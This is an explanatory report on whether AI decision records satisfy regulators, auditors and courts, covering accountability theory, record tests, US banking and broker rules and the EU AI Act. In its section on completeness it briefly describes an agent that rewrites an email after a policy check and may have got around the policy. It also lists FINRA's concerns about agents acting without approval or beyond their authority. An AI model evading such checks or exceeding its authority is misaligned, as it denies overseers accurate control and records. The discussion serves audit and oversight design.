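# Whether AI decision records can satisfy regulators, auditors and courts

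## What is an AI decision record, and what does it mean to be accountable for a decision?

An AI decision record is everything an organisation keeps about one decision that an AI system made or prepared. It includes the inputs, the software versions, the steps the system took, its output, any stated reasons, and whatever people did with the case. Organisations need these records because other people ask about decisions afterwards. A banking supervisor may want to know why a lender turned down a group of applicants. An auditor checks whether a payment had approval, and a court works out who owes damages for a mistake. An applicant who did not get a loan or job usually wants to know why.

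When employees made these decisions, part of the firm's answer to a supervisor or court was in a file, and the rest was in the memory of someone they could call in. When AI makes them, the file can be far more detailed than anything a clerk would have written, but there may be nobody who remembers the case, because nobody handled it. A firm that hands decisions to AI therefore has to know how much of its answer can come from the file.

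In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations in modern societies are more likely to survive if they can document how they used their resources and reconstruct the decisions, rules and actions behind an outcome. If that is right, an AI-run firm that cannot explain its past could lose investors and clients even if its decisions were better than its rivals'. Hannan and Freeman added that the account need not be true, as long as it is coherent and describes proper procedures. This caveat matters more now that software can write a fluent justification for almost anything.

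### Logs, documentation and explanations

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan and the bank's AI system turns her down. The bank will hold several kinds of material relevant to the refusal, and people tend to confuse them.

A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. For a loan application, it might show that the application arrived at 14:02:07, that version 3.2 of the scoring model returned 0.41 against a cut-off of 0.45 at 14:02:09, and that the system sent a refusal a second later. *Documentation* describes the system as a whole, not individual applicants. It covers what the bank built the system for, which past loans it learned from, how testers checked it, and where it performs badly. An *explanation* gives the reasons for a particular decision and is written for the applicant or a reviewer. In this case, it might cite the applicant's high debts and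 a change of job four months ago.

The log, the documentation and the explanation can each be in good order while another fails. The log may be accurate to the millisecond but contain nothing about why the score was 0.41. The documentation may describe a known weakness with people who have just changed jobs, but nobody will connect it to this applicant unless they compare it with her file. The explanation may be clear and polite but wrong. Her decision record consists of the log entries for her case, the data she submitted, the letter she got and the notes of any employee who looked at her case. A reader can use the version number in the log to find the right documentation.

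Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, draw a similar distinction between records that come *from* a system and records *about* it. They also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. 87% said their organisation records automatically, but the most common purposes were to monitor or improve performance (74%) and to check for faults (65%). A log kept for these engineering purposes may be of little use to the woman with the car loan.

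*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports this problem from a live deployment in regulated finance that used AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions through software tools over several steps. The agent software produced logs good enough for debugging, but none of it produced, without extra engineering, a record of each decision from which a lender could state the main reasons for a refusal. The lender needed to know which retrieved document had contributed which factor to the outcome, so the engineers had to capture the messages passing between agents, not only the calls to each model. One deployment is weak evidence about how common the problem is, but it shows how it arises.

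### What accountability consists of

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. The most useful conception here is a narrow one from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case, the bank is the actor and a supervisor might be the forum. The bank hands over the file, and an examiner asks why the cut-off went up in March. The supervisor then judges the bank's conduct and can fine the bank if it finds fault.

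Bovens reports that scholars disagree about whether the last step, consequences, belongs in the definition, and that some would stop at reporting and debate. He includes it because, he argues, an organisation that faces no possibility of consequences is only passing on information. He interprets consequences broadly, to include fines, disciplinary measures, criminal penalties and bad publicity. He does not count transparency as accountability. A bank could publish everything about its scoring model and still owe no particular reader an answer. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, also apply his model to automated decisions in companies, and it does not seem to depend on the actor being a government.

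A decision record can supply all or much of the account required at the first stage of this relationship. The later stages need a person or an organisation, because a record cannot be cross-examined or punished. A court can put a loan officer under oath and cross-examine her, and she risks prosecution if she lies. A supervisor can fine the bank or bar a manager from the industry, and a professional tribunal can strike off an accountant.

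A person can answer a question that nobody foresaw, but a record contains only what someone chose beforehand to store. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this. If checking a rule requires information that the record's format has no place for, nobody can determine from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many events are recorded.

An examiner could plausibly question an AI system itself at the reporting and debating stages, although a model questioned months later would generate a new answer rather than recall the case. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that give accounts, demand them from other agents and improve as a result. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions. It is harder to make an AI system face consequences. Its owner can take away its powers, but the owner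 would pay any fine imposed on it, and a firm whose model a regulator has banned can install another one. Cranefield and Oren propose a research agenda for systems in which many agents interact, and they do not argue that software could answer for a bank in court.

It can be hard to identify the accountable actor because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts and supervisory bodies often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself accountable. A forum can also make the person at the top answer for everyone below, or judge each individual by what he or she did, as medical tribunals do. Another option is to hold every member equally to blame, but Bovens thinks this is appropriate only in special cases, such as small collegiate bodies.

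Automation makes it much harder to judge individuals, because the developer who chose the training data and the manager who set the cut-off may never have seen the loan application. A supervisor can still fine a bank that lends entirely by algorithm as easily as one that employs loan officers. Bovens's model therefore requires someone who can face consequences, which may be a company, but it does not on its own require a human to take part in every decision.

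### Six tests for a decision record

Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes" alongside the problem of many hands. Different forums want different information and apply different standards, so a record that satisfies an auditor may be useless to an unsuccessful applicant. The question of whether a record is good enough is therefore worth splitting into parts.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) starts from a reader's four uses for a record: explaining the decision, seeing the limits of what it settles, deriving it again and challenging it. He ties these uses to what a forum does in Bovens's model, and adds that the record must be true. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and list five conditions for it. The record must show what happened, in what context, whether the system complied with a stated policy and who was responsible, and it must be trustworthy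 as evidence. Neither proposal is about whether the decision was right, so a bank's record could satisfy both even if its decision was terrible. Together, these two recent proposals suggest six tests for a decision record.

*Completeness* means that the record contains every event and detail that bears on the decision. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval the second time. If the record omits the first attempt, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way around it. Auditors care most about completeness, because they draw conclusions about all of a firm's transactions. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that auditing standards already distinguish between whether recorded events happened and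 whether every event was recorded. An agent's own log cannot show that every event was recorded. That requires a record the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway through which every message has to pass.

*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the record since the system made it, or that any change is detectable. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: records with none, records to which a system can only add, records in which each entry is cryptographically linked to its neighbours so that an edit breaks the chain, and records with digital signatures that an outsider can check. Integrity matters most to courts, because the opposing side has every reason to allege tampering. One respondent to Chappidi and colleagues described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. Integrity does not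 ensure that a record is complete, since a signed log can be unaltered even if half the events are missing from it.

*Reconstruction* means establishing from the records what the system saw, did and decided in a given case. For example, if an agent queries a database, the log needs to include the query and the data that came back, not just the fact that the agent ran a query. Reconstruction is probably the test that matters most to supervisors, who often have to work back from a single complaint or loss.

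*Replay* means running the same system again on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same decision. It goes further than reconstruction because it needs a working copy of the system as well as a history of what the system did. It matters most to people who test models, such as a bank's own validation staff and the supervisor who checks their work. A record can pass Brandes's version of this test by stating that nobody can derive the decision again and explaining why. That seems reasonable for a committee's judgement call, but it is too generous for an AI system because a firm could attach the same statement to every decision.

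*Faithful reasons* name the factors that actually produced the output, rather than merely plausible ones. The person affected has the most at stake. If the letter gives her debts as the reason when the model relied on her postcode, she will pay off the debts, apply again and fail again, and she will never bring the challenge she might have won. Faithfulness is also the hardest test to automate. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, introducing a single defect into each variant. A standard format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the rest. A false record can pass even the fuller set of checks he designed. He also thinks timing matters, because a reader cannot tell reasons written down later from a rationalisation, even if they are accurate.

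Nian and colleagues would object to making this a separate test. They argue that five conditions are enough, and that whether a record can be interpreted depends largely on how much detail survives in it. This looks mistaken for reasons, because a record can keep every detail, including the stated reason, and that reason can still be untrue. Their condition about compliance with a policy, however, needs no test of its own here. When a record doesn't show whether a policy was followed, the cause is usually a missing detail, which is a failure of completeness. Cobbe and colleagues caution that even a faithful account of how a model reached its output can miss the real fault, which often lies in the purpose someone used the model for or in an assumption behind its design.

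*Attribution* means that the record links the decision to a person or firm that must answer for it. Professional tribunals depend on it most because they can act only against a named member, while courts and supervisors can often act against the company instead. Zhao and colleagues illustrate its limits with an invented case in which an agent emails a document to an outside address after someone confirms the message in a chat window under an employee's account. The log shows that the confirmation happened, but not that the employee had the authority to approve the email under the firm's own policy. No record of any kind would show what the employee understood or intended.

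### What an agent's records should contain

A scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 produced a consensus with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including leading AI developers, government institutes and academics. Its companion text on agents lists auditability among ten principles. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after a run.

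The practical advice is that developers should log an agent's inputs, each tool call with its parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. They should also log its reasoning, including how it broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its choices. Firms that deploy the agent should make the logs tamper-evident. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the trail coherent from one agent to the next.

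The auditability principle covers completeness, integrity and reconstruction well, but it does not include replay. Attribution comes under a separate principle, on giving each agent a traceable identity. Reasons come under another, on making an agent's decisions understandable, where the contributors acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always match what drove it. They call their findings exploratory and drew heavily on developers' descriptions of their own practices, so the list is better evidence of what the industry regards as good practice than of what regulators, auditors or courts will accept. Logging rejected plans may be the most ambitious item on the list, since a plan the agent never wrote down cannot be logged.

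## What must banks and brokers be able to show their supervisors?

Bank examiners make their reviews even when no one has complained, so they are the outsiders most likely to ask about a bank's AI. In the United States, their guidance has mostly covered models rather than individual decisions. An examiner looking into the car-loan refusal would want to know who built the scoring model, who tested it, and whether anyone with influence had argued against using it. Brokers face more specific rules about records of particular events, and must keep their business messages for years in a form that reveals any alteration.

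### The guidance banks worked under until 2026

For fifteen years the main text was SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk management issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk management means testing, documenting, challenging and monitoring the models a bank relies on. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

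SR 11-7 set a fairly high standard for documentation. Banks were to describe each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. They were also to review every model at least once a year.

This was guidance, not law, but banks seem to have confused the two. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models annually, which suggests that some had thought it did. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding is consistent with how seriously banks took SR 11-7, but it did not let examiners enforce it against them, because the Act governs which agency texts must go to Congress before they take effect.

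### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC sent it to national banks with *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, in which it also withdrew its examination booklet on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have many models, complex models or unusual activities.

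SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new to the definition. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed-rule software that doesn't apply such theories. In the car-loan case, the software that produced the score of 0.41 is clearly a model. The line of code that compares 0.41 with the cut-off of 0.45 and sends out a refusal probably isn't, even though moving the cut-off changes who gets a loan, just as changing the model does. An examiner could still review the cut-off, because the guidance covers how a bank uses a model as well as how it builds one.

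How much work a bank should put into overseeing a model depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it more material.

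The bank itself judges whether a model is material, and the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that treats a few hundred applicants badly in a small loan programme could therefore count as immaterial, unless the bank expects lawsuits or fines. Other laws protect those applicants, including the one that entitles refused borrowers to be told why, but SR 26-2 gives the bank little reason to keep detailed records on them.

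#### Effective challenge

*Effective challenge*, retained from 2011, is probably the most important idea in the guidance. It means critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and get it changed where necessary, from development through to monitoring. They need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about a change. For example, an analyst whose bonus depends on the volume of car loans isn't independent, and a contractor has no standing if nobody has to answer even an excellent memo from them.

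In Bovens's terms this is a small forum inside the bank, although the consequences fall on the model and not on a person.

A bank can document much of this by showing an examiner the memo, the developers' reply and the version history in which the model changed a month later. The critics' standing is harder to document, because a bank that ignored excellent critics would also have a file full of well-argued objections. The examiner has to check whether the bank acted on the objections, and probably has to talk to the people involved.

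AI could do much of a challenger's analysis, and it might find flaws that a human team would miss. But the agencies describe challengers as individuals with standing and influence in the organisation, and software seems unlikely to gain either unless a person takes up its findings and insists on them.

#### Validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and finding where it stops doing so. SR 26-2 divides it into three components. A bank first assesses *conceptual soundness* by examining and documenting the model's design, including the modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements, data selection and the tests the developers ran. The agencies accept that theory won't always help a validator much, and suggest that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or to compare the model with others.

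*Outcomes analysis* compares what the model predicted with what happened. The bank needs the score, date and model version for each past loan to do this, so SR 26-2 creates a need for individual decision records without explicitly calling for them. In lending, outcomes analysis is worst at checking refusals like the woman's, because the bank finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans but never finds out whether she would have.

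*Ongoing monitoring* then tracks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. SR 11-7 was firmer and generally expected validators to have had no part in building the model and no stake in its approval. The independence requirement now comes mostly from the definition of effective challenge, which gives a bank more room to argue that a validator organisationally close to the developers is independent enough.

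#### Names, documents and vendors

The agencies say good governance means specifying who is responsible for the key activities in a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring, and dealing with conflicts of interest between those people. Internal audit should generally check that this system works, without repeating the validators' tests. These arrangements assign responsibility for processes rather than individual decisions. An examiner could find out who approved version 3.2 of a scoring model, but the guidance does not require a person's name to be attached to each refusal that version produces. The guidance also does not penalise the people named, though some countries have separate regimes that do.

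The agencies devote two sentences to documentation. They write that adequate documentation helps support model risk management, for example by keeping operations going, tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, and helping to fix problems. They don't specify what a file should contain or how long a bank should keep it, and they don't mention logs. They have also dropped the 2011 standard that documentation should be detailed enough for a reader unfamiliar with the model to understand it.

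Other parts of SR 26-2 imply some documentation. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models with enough information to understand the risks, validators document the design, and a bank that customises a vendor's model documents and justifies its adjustments. But a bank could follow the guidance fully and still be unable to reconstruct an individual decision. Of the six tests for a decision record, the guidance bears most directly on attribution, though only for the model as a whole, and it doesn't address integrity.

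Vendor models get more attention, which is sensible because many banks buy their models. The principles still apply even if the vendor refuses to hand over its code, data or methodology. The bank should have its own staff or an outside party validate the product, and should understand its design, the data behind it and how well it performs. It should also monitor the results itself. The bank can do much of this without seeing inside the product, by running cases through it and comparing its outputs with what later happened. It is harder for the bank to explain why a vendor's model scored one customer at 0.41, and the explanation may be in a document it has no right to see.

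### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance?

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards for what banks must show their supervisors, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank for having no model inventory.

Under the first footnote, supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. If the bank never validated its car-loan model, the missing validation report is not itself a finding. But if the model approved thousands of borrowers who could not repay, the losses may be evidence of an unsafe practice, and if it rejected people on the basis of race, the bank has broken the law. In either case the bank will want to prove that it took reasonable care, and validation files are the obvious way to do so, even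 though the guidance does not require them.

This is less of a change than it might appear. The same footnote cites rules the agencies adopted in 2021, under which examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance, although they may point to guidance for examples of sound practice. Those rules applied to SR 11-7 for its last five years. The bigger change in 2026 is that the guidance examiners can point to has become much thinner.

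Banks may well keep following the guidance anyway. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it doesn't bind them. But that habit formed when the guidance was more detailed and examiners had their own booklet on how to test for compliance. It is unclear whether the habit will last under guidance whose opening pages allow banks to disregard it.

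### The footnote about generative AI

The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older machine-learning models, such as a conventional credit score. It does not define "generative AI" or "agentic AI".

Under the footnote, a bank must still obey lending law and operate safely when it uses tools the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies write that the bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to those tools. The bank has to work out for itself what evidence would show that it does both.

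Whether SR 26-2 applies to the car-loan system depends on how the system is designed. In one version, a statistical model scores the application, and SR 26-2 applies in full. In a second, an AI agent reads the applicant's bank statements, checks her employer's website and writes a recommendation to refuse, and SR 26-2 doesn't apply. In a third, a language model extracts her income from scanned payslips and passes the figure to the old statistical model. SR 26-2 then covers only the scoring model, but that model's validators are supposed to assess the quality of its inputs, so they would have a reason to check the extracted incomes. Many real systems probably resemble the third, and a bank has some freedom to decide which parts count as the covered model.

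As a result, the best-understood technology gets the fullest guidance. The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

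Outcomes analysis makes little sense for a system that drafts free text, and a bank can't validate a model just once if its vendor updates it every few weeks. Applying the old procedures to such systems could easily have produced files that nobody learned anything from. But the outcomes of an agent that refuses loans can be measured as well as any scorecard's, and effective challenge doesn't depend on the technology. The agencies could have kept those parts of the old procedures. Instead, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. By May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) had interpreted the OCC's half-yearly risk report as a sign of more guidance to come.

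### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, on 4 November 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, taken from an executive order of that autumn, and it includes ordinary systems. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. It is written for examiners, not banks.

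The OCC's central principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a shift from SR 26-2, which excludes fixed-rule software from its definition of a model and treats complexity as adding to a model's inherent risk.

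The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- *Purpose* is about which actions a system may take. A bank might write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data it can reach, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it.
- *Risk* is about what follows if the system gets something wrong, including whether anyone can reverse the action and how hard it hits customers.
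- *Control* covers the means of preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions, from human approval to cybersecurity.
- *Oversight* establishes who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- *Resilience* is the bank's ability to detect and contain a failure, and to recover from it, while critical business carries on.
- *Assurance* supplies evidence that the controls still work. Testing, vendor risk and internal audit belong here, and so does the component on documentation and auditability.

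Under the assurance pillar, an examiner asks whether the controls continue to operate effectively. A log showing that every payment above $10,000 waited for approval would be good evidence that they do, but it would give little evidence of why the agent proposed the payment.

Several other components also concern records. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, describes an inventory that may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origins, degree of autonomy and monitoring. Under data governance, a bank may consider the data a system creates as well as the data it receives, including prompts, outputs and logs. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. On compliance, the OCC says that AI does not change a bank's legal duties but can make it harder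 to explain an outcome or notice a breach.

#### Two kinds of human control

Under the framework, human-in-the-loop control means that a person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop control means that a person monitors the system and has, in Morrison Foerster's summary, both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether an action can be undone.

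"Practical ability" is the demanding part of the requirement. If an agent sends 500 payments a minute and the screen of the person overseeing it refreshes once an hour, that person has the authority to stop a bad payment but cannot do so in time. A bank could document the authority with an organisation chart, but it would need something like a record of drills or past interventions, with times, to document the ability.

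The OCC also reports in a footnote that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which is human-in-the-loop control under the OCC's own definitions. The footnote doesn't name the reviewer, but James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, so it is clear who is accountable for it.

#### No expectations for banks

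The OCC stresses that its framework for bank examiners creates no supervisory expectations. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to use the framework, even to assess themselves, and don't need a separate statement of how much AI risk they will accept. Examiners should look at how AI contributes to familiar risks, such as credit losses and compliance failures, rather than treat it as a separate risk category.

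The document is still a published list of what examiners may consider, and any sensible compliance department will read it that way. But nearly every suggestion in it uses "may" or "could". A bank that logs every step an agent takes and a bank that logs only final outputs can both claim to be consistent with it. Which one gets into trouble will depend on the examiner's judgement and on whether something has already gone wrong.

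### What examiners have been asking

Without waiting for the framework, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination by mid-2026, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners pressed banks, in writing and in person, about higher-risk uses, including lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They were mainly gathering facts and did not require particular practices. Schroeder adds that US regulators have asked banks how they use and monitor advanced models and what limits they place on them.

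These questions are about the bank's control of its systems, and a bank could answer all of them without producing any decision records. A follow-up question would be harder to answer without records. If a bank tells an examiner that its sanctions-screening agent can't clear a match without approval, the examiner would naturally ask next for last month's matches and their approvals. Through this kind of fact-finding, the agencies also learn what banks can produce, which will presumably influence what they ask for later.

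State regulators published their own guide first. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) released an AI framework to help state examiners assess state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those banks fall below the $30 billion mark at which SR 26-2 is meant to be most relevant, so the state framework may be the closest thing small lenders have to a list of documents to keep ready.

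### Canada and the United Kingdom

Supervisors elsewhere have kept generative AI within their model guidance. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and requires only that the model process input data to generate results, so the results need not be numbers. The agent that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal would therefore count as a model at a bank in Toronto but not at one in New York.

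In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA's) supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to important rule-based software that isn't a model, which would cover the bank's cut-off of 0.45. Each firm must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

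SS1/23 is also much stricter than SR 26-2 about documentation. A bank's file on a model should allow an independent expert to understand how the model works, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate its results. That comes close to requiring replay, which is manageable for a credit score but may be very difficult for a language model on a vendor's servers. The US agencies avoided this difficulty by leaving such systems out of SR 26-2. British banks must meet the standard or explain to their supervisor why they can't.

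### What brokers have to keep

Binding rules set out brokers' duties, and regulators punish breaches even if no customer has lost anything. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep ledgers and daily records of trades for six years. They must also keep copies of communications that relate to their business, including internal memos, for three years, with easy access for the first two.

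Until the SEC amended it in 2022, the rule also required brokers that stored records electronically to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Brokers can now choose instead to keep a complete time-stamped audit trail, which shows every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must be able to recreate the original record from the trail. The US banking guidance contains nothing this precise. However, the trail covers only changes to an agent's stored output, not the reasons for that output.

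A broker can be fined heavily just for failing to keep records. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because it had not preserved business messages that employees sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email.

#### Supervision under FINRA's rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also requires each firm, under Rule 3110, to run a supervisory system, with written procedures, reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The firm must put a registered principal (a manager who has passed FINRA's qualifying examinations) in charge of each type of business and assign each registered employee to a supervisor.

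When a broker's supervisors review correspondence, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action it took on a significant problem. FINRA specifies that merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. A supervisor can delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. A broker's records of human review are therefore more specific than any that US banking guidance describes, although a name and a date can't show how carefully the reviewer read the message.

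Rule 3110 is about supervising people and lines of business, and an AI agent is neither. However, FINRA told firms in a June 2024 notice that its rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. For instance, if a firm uses AI to review staff emails, its procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy. The firm and the principal who supervises the business in which an agent operates are therefore responsible for the agent's conduct.

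FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists risks from AI agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding their authority, and using chains of reasoning so long that the outcome becomes hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking what agents do and decide, restricting their behaviour, and working out where to put a human in the loop. The report creates no new legal requirements.

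#### Are prompts and outputs records?

Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention prompts, so whether it covers a particular prompt or output depends on what kind of communication or record that is. If a broker's chatbot tells a customer that a bond fund suits her, the firm has sent a communication about its business and has to keep it. If an employee uses AI to draft an email and sends it, the firm has to keep the email, but the case for keeping the rejected drafts is weaker. The hardest case is an adviser who asks an internal assistant which of his clients hold too much of one stock. If he had sent the same question to a colleague in writing, it would have been an internal communication of the kind the rule covers, but it is debatable whether a question to software is a communication.

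FINRA's 2026 report doesn't settle which AI records a firm must keep. It mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version was in use and when, as ways to monitor generative AI. It gives accountability and troubleshooting as the reasons for keeping the logs. A cautious firm will keep everything, given what J.P. Morgan paid. If an agent placed a bad trade, a firm that kept only what the rule plainly covers would still have the order and the confirmation to the customer, but it might have no record of which documents the agent had read beforehand or what other trades it had considered.

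## What does the EU AI Act require of logs and human overseers, and from when?

The EU AI Act is binding and specifically about AI, unlike the US guidance for banks, which isn't binding, and the rules for brokers, which are binding but cover messages and trades. The Act requires certain AI systems to be able to keep logs, and the firms that use those systems to have competent people oversee them. A firm that breaches these duties will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but less than a month before then, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

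Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the dates from which the AI Act's duties apply, but changed the duties themselves much less. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up of the whole Act, shows no changes to the articles on logging, human oversight and retention. A guide from 2024 therefore still describes the requirements of those articles correctly, but gives outdated dates.

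The Act places duties on both the *provider* and the *deployer* of a high-risk AI system. Suppose the car lender is a French bank that buys its scoring system from a software vendor. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties apply to both.

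### What the vendor has to write and build

Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the information they need to check. An annex lists what it must contain at a minimum, including the system's purpose, design, data and testing. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended that option to somewhat larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps.

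Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime. The vendor must design the logging to help people notice when the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed so much that the original assessment no longer holds. The logging should also support the vendor's monitoring after the sale and let the bank monitor the system in use.

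Under Article 13, the vendor must make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions cover the system's accuracy and what could reduce it. They also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output and, "where relevant", how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions may well be the most useful thing the bank receives, because the technical documentation is for authorities and the bank has no general right to see it. If the system can't produce information that explains its scores, the vendor will have little to write about explanations, even though Article 86 gives refused applicants a right to an explanation from the bank.

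Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system should enable an overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it in any particular case;
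- stop the system.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each score, so it is compatible with what the OCC calls a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts significant decisions about people made without human involvement. The AI Act has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. In those cases, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

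### What the bank has to do

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, the bank must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Article 27 also requires a bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The assessment must describe the human oversight, and the bank must report the results to the authority.

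The Act does not define competence or limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and Article 26 preserves a bank's freedom to organise its own staff. A bank could therefore assign one employee to oversee ten thousand applications a day. An authority that objected would probably have to argue that the employee lacked the necessary support. The Act places the duty on the bank, so the bank would pay any fine.

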